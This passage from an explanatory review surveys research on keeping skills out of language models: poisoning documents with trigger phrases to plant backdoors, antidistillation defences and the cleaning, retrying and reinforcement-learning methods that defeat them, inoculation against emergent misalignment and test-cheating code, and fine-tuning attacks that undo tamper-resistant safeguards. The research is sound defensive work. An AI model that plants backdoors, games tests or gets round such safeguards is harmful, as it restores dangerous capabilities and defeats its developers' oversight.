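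It's also unclear which developers the alteration would stop. A responsible developer doesn't want the dangerous skill, and would probably delete the text if the publisher labelled it. Someone who does want the skill has a reason to look for older copies, compare versions, or try every available way of undoing the alteration. That leaves developers who train on whatever text they collect without checking it. Altered text might keep some hazardous knowledge out of their models, but only if hardly any unaltered copies exist.

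Altered papers could be more useful as a supplement to filtering. Someone who downloads a filtered model and wants to restore its knowledge of pathogens needs text to fine-tune it on, and recent text methods are designed to spoil fine-tuning. But the attacker needs relatively few documents, few enough to clean carefully. O'Brien and colleagues used fewer than 25,000 papers.

### Why a few hundred documents can implant a behaviour

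Research on data poisoning seems at first to suggest that a publisher could change a model's behavior by altering very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data that began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. After training on 250 of these, every model produced gibberish when given the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

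The number of documents needed hardly depended on how much other text the model was trained on. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests only after a trigger.

Implanting a behaviour like this is easier than withholding a skill because the billions of clean documents in the corpus don't interfere. The trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so the model learns what should follow it from them alone. A hazardous technique appears in clean documents too, and the model learns it from those as well, so a protector has to close off every source.

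A protector could try to use poisoning defensively by planting documents in which the name of a pathogen is followed by gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest two problems. Their models did not respond to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a user might avoid the gibberish by rewording a question. And in their experiments with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The name of a real pathogen would also appear in plenty of clean text, which would work against the planted documents from the start.

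*TextCloak* seems to teach models a bad way of answering rather than withhold information from them, which may also explain why it worked with only a fifth of the questions altered.

The poisoning results also weaken the case for relying on high coverage. If 250 poisoned documents have the same effect among 260 billion tokens as among 12 billion, a few hundred clean documents on a hazardous technique may not become harmless just because the corpus around them grows. Shilov and colleagues similarly conclude that filters would have to become more accurate as models get larger. But writing gibberish after a trigger is much simpler than carrying out a laboratory method, so the 250 figure is weak evidence of how many documents a model would need to learn a real skill.

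### Text for scientists but not for models

The threat model in *TextCloak* is close to the journal's problem. The owner of a text, such as course materials or clinical records, is happy for people to read it but doesn't agree to its use as training data. Laboratory methods are a harder case than exam questions, because a reader may rely on every detail. A protocol with one wrong temperature could easily pass *TextCloak*'s check for similar meaning and still ruin an experiment.

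Even a perfect alteration could be lost when someone describes the same method in new words. A scientist who understands a method can explain it in a review article, a lecture or a textbook, and the new description won't contain the protective wording. The alterations in *TextCloak* withstood automatic paraphrasing, but that may be because a faithful paraphrase preserves them. A harder test would be to have a model extract the steps of a method and write them up from scratch, and *TextCloak* doesn't report one.

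Rewriting of this kind is already routine. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, to turn thousands of threat-related papers into lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They trained their filter on the results so that it would recognise hazardous material in unfamiliar formats. A trainer could use the same procedure to produce clean training text from altered papers, as long as the rewriting model could understand them.

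A journal that wants to limit a method to scientists could instead control who can read it, and developers can similarly control who can use a model. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users one with full capabilities, which a developer could make by training the filtered model further on the removed text. Selective Gradient Masking would produce both from one training run, since the hazardous knowledge stays in the model until the developer erases the reserved parameters. Scientists would then have both the papers and a model that can interpret them, although anyone who could open the papers could still paste them into the public model.

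## Can a model's outputs be made useless for training a copy?

A company that sells access to a language model has much more control over its text than a journal has over a paper, because the journal can alter the paper only once, before anyone trains on it, while the company can alter each answer as the model produces it. Many such companies want to stop other developers from using those answers for distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) note in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that a student can reach reasoning ability comparable to its teacher's after fine-tuning on only tens of thousands of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

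The companies mainly want to protect an expensive product, but copying also poses a safety risk. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) note in *Antidistillation Sampling* that distilled models often fail to inherit safe behaviour, such as resistance to attempts to extract harmful answers. A student could therefore gain a dangerous skill without the teacher's tendency to refuse to use it.

Protecting a model's outputs is the closest thing to unlearnable data that works for language models. The company that runs the model wants answers that are useful to customers but of little use for training a student model. It avoids several problems that weaken the protection of published data. It generates every output, so it can protect all of them. It can also change the protection at any time and train its own student models to check that the protection works.

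The company also can't change answers that a trainer has already collected, and the student is usually a pretrained model that has already learned a good deal. The trainer may have clean text from elsewhere, including from rival models. *TextCloak* alters only the questions, but here the trainer writes those. The company can alter only the answers, which are what its customers pay for.

### Choosing words that would harm a student

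A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token from a list of probabilities. Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which shifts each draw towards tokens that would make a student model trained on them worse. The company doesn't know which student the trainer will use, so it estimates the harm on a small model of its own, called the proxy student. Huang and colleagues used a surrogate model in the same way for images.

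The obvious way to measure the harm would be to train the proxy for one step on each possible next token and see how much its loss on a set of test problems rises. Doing this for a whole vocabulary at every position would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. They compute the gradient *g* of the proxy's loss on the problems once, and save a second copy of the proxy moved slightly in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at the problems. The score of a token *x* is then

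*Δ*(*x*) = [ ln *p*(*x*; *θ* + *εg*) − ln *p*(*x*; *θ*) ] / *ε*

where *θ* is the proxy's parameters and *ε* is a small number. A token scores high if the worsened copy finds it more likely than the original proxy does. Training on such tokens makes the proxy worse at the problems, and the company hopes that the same will be true of the trainer's student. Running the two copies once at each position scores every token in the vocabulary.

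The teacher then draws the next token with probability proportional to

exp( ln *p*ₜ(*x*) / *τ* + *λΔ*(*x*) )

Here *p*ₜ is the teacher's original probability, *τ* is the temperature (higher values make sampling more random) and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. Suppose *τ* is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If *λΔ* is 1 higher for the second token, its probability rises from 40% to 64%. The same difference would raise a token that started at 0.1% to only about 0.3%, so weak protection mostly changes the text where the teacher gives several tokens similar probabilities. If the difference were 10, that unlikely token would have a 96% chance of appearing, and the text would become incoherent.

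Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH. The teacher had 7 billion parameters. The proxy and the student had about 3 billion each and came from different model families. At the same teacher accuracy, students learned much less from protected traces than from traces made at a higher temperature. Protected traces could leave the student worse than before distillation while the teacher still got 70% of the problems right, whereas raising the temperature alone had that effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

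The published examples show damage that accuracy on the final answer doesn't measure, but that a customer who reads the working would certainly notice. At a setting where the teacher was right 71% of the time, its answer to a problem about a painter's sales began with strings of "fiber" and a statement that it could only provide "XML-RPC requests". It then solved the problem correctly.

### Protecting the reasoning without spoiling it

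Some companies already protect their models' reasoning by hiding it or showing only a summary, so customers can't see most of it. Ding and colleagues wanted to keep the information in the reasoning while making it harder for a copy to learn from. Their method, PART, has the original model write its reasoning normally, then uses a small model to rewrite that reasoning in two ways.

First, the rewriter removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words carry little information about the problem, but student models assign them low probability, so they produce large gradients. Second, it moves each intermediate conclusion before its supporting reasoning. People are used to reading a result before its proof, but a model that writes the result first has to guess it without having generated the reasoning.

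Ding and colleagues tested PART on students of up to 32 billion parameters. The largest scored 54.2% on a difficult mathematics competition after training on the original traces and 46.9% after training on the rewritten ones. Its average over four tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 69.8% to 63.7%. The same average fell by 11 points for a student with 14 billion parameters. In a questionnaire, 31 people each compared two rewritten traces with the originals, and most judged them about as informative. The rewriting increased the computation required by only about 4%.

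PART looks far more usable than antidistillation sampling, but a student that scores 46.9% has still learned from its teacher, or at least has not lost much. The results don't include the students' scores before distillation, so we can't calculate what share of the gain PART blocked. Ding and colleagues varied the student's size and the amount of data but did not test a trainer who rewrites the traces again.

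Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that a protection should also be hard to notice, since a trainer who can spot damaged traces can throw them away. Their method uses the teacher's attention, the mechanism by which the model refers back to earlier text, to find sentences in a finished trace that strongly influence what follows. It deletes whole sentences from this set, removing those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work before deleting any that contain calculations. The teacher's final answers stay the same, and students trained on the edited traces did worse the more sentences the method deleted.

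The deletions are less well hidden than the title suggests. On GSM8K, a language model rated the original traces 4.89 on average for coherence, fluency and completeness. The average fell to 4.68 with up to five sentences deleted, 3.12 with ten, and 1.06 with 30. Hartman and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. On MATH, five deletions raised perplexity by 24%, compared with 2% for antidistillation sampling at the weakest setting they tried. Antidistillation sampling is easier to detect by its repetition, because its traces contained about 600 repeated tokens on average.

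*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the protection into the teacher. It leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged and trains a small added component, an adapter, to shift the teacher's next-token probabilities. The training uses a proxy student to find where imitation is easily disrupted, and it penalises the adapter for moving too far from the teacher's normal output. The adapter is also mostly limited to tokens that were already likely.

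When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was about 79% to 80%, the student averaged 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling. The adapter also produced more fluent text. Generating a batch of answers took 26 seconds with neither method, 32 with the adapter, and 89 with antidistillation sampling, which has to run the proxy at every token. The gains in fluency and speed are useful, but three points is a small improvement in protection, and the teacher still lost about a tenth of its accuracy.

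### A trainer who cleans the data

Most of these tests assume a passive trainer, who asks each question once and trains on the answer. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* how much the results depend on that assumption. They describe trainers by how many queries the trainers can make, how many different questions they have, and what the company's interface lets them do. The researchers repeated the GSM8K test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 questions, considering only settings at which the teacher stayed at least 70% accurate.

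Deleting repeated passages from the collected traces alone raised the student's score above its undistilled level at all of these settings. This takes no extra queries and no knowledge of the protection, so the trainer in the original test could have done it. Savani and colleagues' most striking result, that a 70% accurate teacher can leave its student with a lower score than before distillation, therefore depends on the trainer not looking at the data.

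Libon and colleagues recovered most of the remaining lost accuracy by letting the trainer ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three weakest settings, allowing twice as many queries as questions raised the student's accuracy nearly to that of a student trained on unprotected text. They suggest that a fair limit would give the trainer at least as many attempts as a customer would need to get a correct answer, since the customer would also ask again after a wrong one. Stronger protection causes more wrong answers, which justifies allowing the trainer more queries. At the stronger settings, the queries allowed under this rule restored almost all of the student's accuracy.

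The student also gained about five more points if users could supply the first word of the model's reply. Anthropic removed this feature with Claude Opus 4.6, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, still offered it. A company can therefore strengthen its protection by limiting access to its model, an option the owner of a published photograph doesn't have.

Unlike removing repetition, retrying wrong answers requires knowing the right ones. That is easy with GSM8K, which comes with solutions, but a trainer who wants a skill nobody has written tests for would have to check the answers some other way.

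Newer protections leave fewer obvious marks, but cleaning the traces can still help a trainer. Dao and colleagues simulated a trainer who discards the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity. When the teacher's accuracy was about 65%, this filtering raised the accuracy of the student trained on the adapter's output from 34.2% to 44.6%. The student trained on antidistillation sampling's output improved only from 38.6% to 41.3%, so the adapter went from the stronger protection to the weaker one. At teacher accuracies of about 84% and above, the adapter remained stronger after filtering. Hartman and colleagues found that asking four times and keeping the longest trace did not help a trainer against their deletions. Neither group has reported a test against paraphrasing.

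Libon and colleagues also cite work by Allouah and colleagues, in which a student model that gave more weight to the most useful traces learned substantially more than a passive one. Adaptive trainers similarly learned more from protected images.

### What reinforcement learning restores

A serious trainer would also follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, as developers commonly do. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that small models did best with both. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 19.8% on three mathematics tests after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both.

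They then applied antidistillation sampling at several strengths. The low setting cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% of its normal level, the mild setting by 30% and the high setting by 86%. The table gives the students' average scores on the same three tests, before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The first row is for students that were not trained by distillation.

| Teacher's traces | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
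|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unprotected | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low protection | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild protection | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High protection | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

Mild protection lowered the Qwen student's score by more than seven points after distillation, but the difference disappeared after reinforcement learning. Only the high setting did lasting harm to the student, and it also cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, which makes the teacher useless to customers.

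This is good evidence that damage to a student's score can be temporary, but weaker evidence that the protection failed to withhold anything, because even the unprotected traces barely helped. A Qwen student trained without the teacher's traces reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone, and unprotected distillation added only 0.3 points.

The Llama student is a better test, since unprotected traces raised its final score by 3.6 points. The protection lasted here, with students trained on protected traces finishing two to three points below the one that skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues accept that antidistillation sampling can sometimes work, but suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. They also doubt that any company would accept a 10% loss of accuracy. Weaker settings had no noticeable effect on the Llama student, even before reinforcement learning.

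So "easily break" is too strong in general, but a low score after distillation can mislead because reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the model sometimes finds, and Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increases the range of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts. If a student solves a problem once in every 200 attempts on average, a test that allows one attempt will almost always record a failure, yet the student has a 47% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning can build on those rare successes, so a protection has to remove them too if it is to withhold the skill.

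All these students had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics. Whether protected traces would hold back a much larger student is an open question.

### Looking beyond a single answer

Javaheri and colleagues think companies should look for patterns across many queries. A request for a proof could come from a mathematician or from someone collecting training data, and removing steps from the answer would hurt both. A large set of related requests reveals more about the sender's purpose. But trainers spread their requests over many accounts, and companies seem mostly to recognise such campaigns afterwards.

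*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make extra accounts less useful for training a copy without having to detect them. A model's answer depends on the question and on the random numbers used to sample it. The company sorts questions into groups with similar meanings. Every account gets the same random numbers for its first question in a group, a different set for its second, and so on. A customer with one account gets answers of the usual quality and variety. A trainer who uses 50 accounts to ask the same question, as each account's first in that group, gets the same answer 50 times.

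In the simplest version of the analysis, which leaves out the questions, *K* accounts making *T* requests each get only *T* different answers instead of *KT*. The upper limit on the gap between the student's training loss and its loss on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* rather than 1/√(*KT*), so with 100 accounts it is ten times as high as it would be without the protection. In experiments with a large Qwen teacher, the method also lowered students' scores in mathematics and programming.

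This approach avoids the usual trade-off between protecting the model and serving customers, but it works only against trainers who need more answers than one account can collect. Each answer is still good training data. Someone who asks different kinds of questions from different accounts also gets more variety, and how much protection the approach gives depends on how wide a range of questions the skill involves. A trainer who needs only a few hundred answers about a narrow technique might be unaffected.

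Another option is to alter answers only for suspicious users. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the style of the teacher model's reasoning when a detector has flagged the user. They do this by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity as it writes. The reasoning may become full of jargon, digress into an irrelevant problem, or follow a wrong path before returning to the right one. The style changes from one request to the next, so a trainer can't filter out a single pattern.

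Ngo and Chattopadhyay present this as a cheap deterrent that makes copying more expensive. A trainer whose account is banned knows to open another one, but may not notice altered answers until after paying for the data and training a student model on it. However, they assume a working detector without testing one, and detection is the hard part when each account behaves like an ordinary customer. A researcher flagged by mistake would get worse explanations without knowing why.

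Making distillation more expensive can be worthwhile even if a determined trainer eventually succeeds, because the trainer has to compare it with the alternatives. Libon and colleagues recommend basing the trainer's budget in tests on the cost of training a comparable model another way. They also warn that a protection with unstated limits can be worse than none if companies and regulators rely on it and stop looking for something better.

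### Testing whether a student has gained a dangerous skill

To learn whether protected outputs keep a dangerous skill out of a student, a developer has to continue the test through whatever a serious trainer would do next. That includes cleaning the data, querying the teacher again, fine-tuning on clean text and reinforcement learning. Researchers have also not tested *TextCloak* against later training on clean text. The developer should compare the student with one that gets the same later training but never sees the teacher's answers. Without that comparison, the Qwen result would look like a complete failure of the protection and the Llama result like a partial recovery.

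Reinforcement learning may also help less with some dangerous skills than with mathematics. A computer can check a sum instantly and can often check whether an attack on software works. Checking a laboratory method takes materials, equipment and time, so a trainer could not easily run thousands of attempts. Damage to a student's knowledge of biology might therefore last longer than damage to its arithmetic, although none of these studies tested that.

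A company can also refuse to answer questions on hazardous subjects, which is the counterpart of deleting hazardous text from a training set. Javaheri and colleagues consider refusals in a specific field a sensible defence. They cite a report by Anthropic that its safeguards against cybersecurity questions stopped a rival from using Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills. Refusals also turn away people with good reasons to ask, which is easier to justify for a narrow field than for a broad one. A company can't refuse to demonstrate reasoning or programming in general, because it sells those abilities, and a student model that learns them can then apply them to a dangerous subject.

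## Can a model be built to resist learning from harmful data?

A company that sells access to a model can refuse to answer hazardous questions. But many companies also let customers fine-tune their models, and some publish the parameters for anyone to download. In both cases, other people choose the training data, so any protection has to be in the model itself or in the training procedure.

A developer's options depend on who trains the model. Developers who train it themselves can temporarily change the model so that it has little to learn from harmful examples, much as error-minimizing noise leaves a model little to learn from pictures. They have no control over training by an attacker who has downloaded the parameters, so they can only prepare the model beforehand.

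### Temporary parameters that already give the harmful answer

Fine-tuning easily undoes the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on just ten harmful questions with harmful answers. The share of its answers to harmful test requests that got the worst possible harmfulness rating rose from 0% to 23%.

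A model trained to refuse gives a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss on such an answer is high and fine-tuning changes the parameters a lot. A model that already gave harmful answers would have little to learn from the same data, but nobody would want to deploy it. Zhou and colleagues get around this by putting the harmful behaviour in a small set of extra parameters, called security vectors, which they can remove later:

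1. Freeze the model, add the security vectors and train only these on 100 harmful examples, until the combined model gives the harmful answers.
2. Refine the vectors with Huang and colleagues' min-min procedure, so that they keep working as the main parameters change.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new data with the vectors switched on but frozen, so that only the main parameters can change.
4. Switch the vectors off before anyone uses the model.

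The table shows the share of answers that got the worst rating, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The "obedient agent" examples contain nothing openly harmful but teach the model to follow every instruction.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 60% | 0% |
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
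| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples and 100 invented profiles | 54% | 0% |

The protected models trained for more epochs than the unprotected ones, so a lack of training doesn't explain the zeros. Their general knowledge hardly changed. Protection weakened when the learning rate was five times the rate used to make the vectors, but making new vectors at the higher rate restored it. A developer who runs the training can use the same rate for both.

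The protected model could still learn other things. It learned to reproduce exactly all the profiles in the last row, which describe people who don't exist. After training on the "obedient agent" examples, it introduced itself as an obedient agent but still refused to explain shoplifting. The 2024 version of the paper reports that security vectors can also keep a model from learning to hallucinate, or state false information as fact.

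### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea without any extra parameters. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish during training, the training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

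They also used it against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this general malice on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the one trained on insecure code continued to write it.

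Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether useful skills survive. In one experiment, they trained a small model on programming solutions that cheat by passing only the test case shown. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example was a cheat. It had apparently learned to write working code without learning to cheat.

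The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped prevent a model from learning to flatter users, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

Preventative steering adds the trait to the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. The developer has the model process answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtracts one average pattern of activity from the other. The result is a direction *v* that represents the trait. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces the activity *h* at a chosen layer with

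*h* + *εv*

where *ε* sets the strength, and stops adding *v* once training is over. In a test described in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, both methods completely prevented emergent misalignment in a model with 32 billion parameters fine-tuned on 6,000 wrong answers to trivia questions.

### Two ways to remove the pressure to learn

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared steering and inoculation on data that teaches both an "evil" personality and a harmless habit, writing in capitals. They set each method to a strength that left about half of the habit's effect. Ordinary training raised the model's evil score to 91.7 out of 100, compared with 33.3 for steering and 31.6 for inoculation. Stronger settings blocked the evil trait almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals.

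The methods scored similarly but work differently. Inoculation lowered the average loss on the evil training text from 3.70 to 3.36, as the error-minimizing account predicts. Steering raised it to 3.97. A random vector of the same size raised the loss about as much but gave almost no protection.

Steering seems to work by adding more of the trait than fitting the training data requires, so training pushes the model's own activity away from the trait. Grant and colleagues tested this by changing the gradients directly. When they forced the part of the gradient along the trait direction to oppose the trait, a model trained on evil data had an evil score of 0.5, compared with 90.0 after normal training. Removing that part of the gradient left the score at 89.6, so a model can also learn the trait without it.

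This resembles the results for images, where noise that raises the loss can also stop a network from generalising. A method that only leaves a model nothing to learn does little about what the model has already learned. When a model that was already evil continued training on evil data, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation lowered it by less than one point.

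### Blocking a tendency without blocking a skill

These methods mostly change what a model tends to do. Ten harmful examples can't have taught LLaMA much about crime, so fine-tuning probably made it more likely to use information it had already learned. Security vectors prevented that change, which is valuable, but the experiment doesn't show that they can stop a model from learning new information.

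In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the learning of new knowledge more directly by teaching a model 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Steering against hallucination returned hallucination to its starting level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%, so it blocked only 16% of the gain in knowledge. Chen and Arditi wanted this loss to be small because they were trying to let the model learn the facts.

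Inoculation also might not block a new capability if a developer tried it, because the instruction has to bring out the behaviour before training, and no instruction can make a model recite a laboratory method it has never learned. Tan and colleagues saw this limit on a small scale when "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish only after they had taught the model that Bob speaks Spanish.

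Security vectors could hold new knowledge because the developer trains them. But 100 examples were enough to cover 1,000 others only because they all involve the same behaviour, answering instead of refusing. Facts don't generalise that way, so training the vectors on 100 steps from various hazardous methods wouldn't let them predict 1,000 different steps. The loss on those steps would stay high, and the main parameters would learn them. The developer would need to train the vectors on nearly all the hazardous material, and a developer who had identified that material could delete it instead. Shilov and colleagues' Selective Gradient Masking avoids part of this problem because it also works on some unlabelled text.

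A blocked tendency can still come back. Tan and colleagues found that ordinary-looking instructions about writing code could bring out malicious behavior in inoculated models, which is why they distinguish their method from unlearning. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

Steering also has side effects that knowledge tests don't reveal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against hallucination while training it on hallucinated answers. The hallucination score stayed at 77%, but the success rate of one set of harmful requests fell from 72% to 4%. Steering a Llama model against flattery raised the success rate from 8% to 12%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller change may be due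 to chance.

### What a defence against a hostile trainer has to do

Security vectors, inoculation and steering work only if whoever runs the training uses them. They could help a company whose customers upload harmful data to its fine-tuning service, because the company still controls the training procedure, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave them out.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a defence would need to achieve in that case. They assume the attacker has harmful data and can afford a certain number of training steps, but can't afford to train a capable model from scratch. The developer picks a measure of harmfulness *f* and the highest acceptable level *φ*. If *M*ₜ is the protected model after *t* steps of the attack, a successful defence meets these conditions:

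- Resistance: *f*(*M*ₜ) ≤ *φ*. Strong resistance means this holds for every *t*, however long the attack. Weak resistance means it holds until the attack has cost more than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: before any attack, the protected model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
- Generalisation: a defence built with one set of harmful examples also works against others, since the developer won't have the attacker's data.
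- Trainability: users can fine-tune the protected model on harmless tasks about as quickly as the original.

Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that can't learn anything new is still safe from the attack. But they warn that such a model would give ordinary users a reason to remove the defence. Trainability may also conflict with resistance, because a biologist's harmless data and an attacker's data can contain much of the same background knowledge.

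Stability corresponds to the requirement that an altered photograph still look good. Weak resistance has no real equivalent in the image experiments, which usually report accuracy but not how much training was needed to reach it. For open models, weak resistance is the more realistic goal, since even a model that resists perfectly doesn't stop someone who can afford to train a new one.

### Training against simulated attacks

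The best-known attempt to meet these conditions is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated opponent changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs:

1. Start with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text.
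2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps on data that would restore the hazardous knowledge.
3. Measure how confidently the attacked model predicts hazardous text, and work out how to change the original parameters so that it would be less confident.
4. Make that change, along with one that preserves ordinary performance, and return to the second step. For hazardous knowledge, this repeats 750 times.

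The whole procedure aims at

min over *θ* of *λ*₁ 𝔼 [ *R*( attack(*θ*) ) ] + *λ*₂ *K*(*θ*)

where attack(*θ*) is the parameters after a simulated attack. *R* is low when the attacked model is uncertain about hazardous text, *K* is low when the unattacked model still works normally, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance. This is another two-level problem, like the one facing the protector of images. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid backpropagating through the simulated attack by treating the change it makes to the parameters as fixed.

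The choice of *R* matters. Researchers working on other kinds of model had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. Making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next token instead worked throughout the simulated attack.

They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model with up to 26 versions of fine-tuning, most 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The figures after attack are averages. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

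| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU seems almost as effective as TAR before an attack, but is less effective after one. However, TAR falls well short of stability because it lowers accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points on average. TAR was also less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model and 73% of the time against the ordinary model.

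The averages also make TAR look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. In biology, most of the 26 attacks left accuracy near 25%, but six raised it above 50%, and one of those raised it to 68%, almost as high as with no safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was weaker against some attacks unlike those used in its training, and suggest that developers could patch such weaknesses by simulating more kinds of attack.

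### Small changes to the test

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, using the models their developers had released. Both defences sometimes failed under small changes to the evaluation, including random variation between runs. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks on its biology safeguard failed completely and the third partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the most successful run of each raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60%.

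Some of the hazardous knowledge had stayed in the models. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45% in a different format, without any fine-tuning. A later version fixed this, but was too cautious about harmless biology. Fine-tuning on harmless material also restored much of the knowledge that TAR and RepNoise were supposed to have removed. Since that material didn't contain the knowledge, the models must have kept it in some form. Some image networks had also kept knowledge even though they failed the usual test.

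Qi and colleagues suspect that in some tests TAR worked by making the early steps of fine-tuning unstable. Such a defence depends on how the attacker trains, which the developer does not control.

They don't conclude that such defences are worthless, since the defences may still make some attacks harder. They recommend stating exactly which attacks a defence has withstood. Calling a language model "tamper-resistant" doesn't give that information. Manufacturers of safes already provide it, and one rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

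Research in 2026 continued to test and develop defences against tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) is a single set of tests covering several types of attack, including fine-tuning, poisoned training data and direct changes to a model's internal activity. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can defeat these defences. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) favours scaling up the attacks that a developer simulates during training.

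### What a simulated attacker can stand in for

Larger simulations may help, since simulation has partly worked already. Models trained with TAR against simulated attacks of 64 steps withstood many attacks of 500 steps, so the protection can extend to longer versions of the attacks used in training.

But as with image noise, a simulation mainly covers the training methods its designer thought of and others that behave similarly. Someone trying to break the defence will look for a method the designer left out.

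An attacker who holds a model's parameters has the same advantage as a company that has already scraped a photograph, because later defences can't change the copy. The attacker can start again from the original file after every failed attempt, and can easily measure progress with the tests that developers use to show that the knowledge is gone.

Safeguards like TAR have a further weakness if the knowledge is still in the model, because the attacker only has to uncover it. With O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, the attacker had to supply the missing knowledge, which probably explains why those models resisted attack for longer. A developer who keeps the parameters private can also correct mistakes. If a customer finds a way around the protection on a fine-tuning service, the developer can withdraw the customer's model, change the procedure and check the next dataset more carefully.
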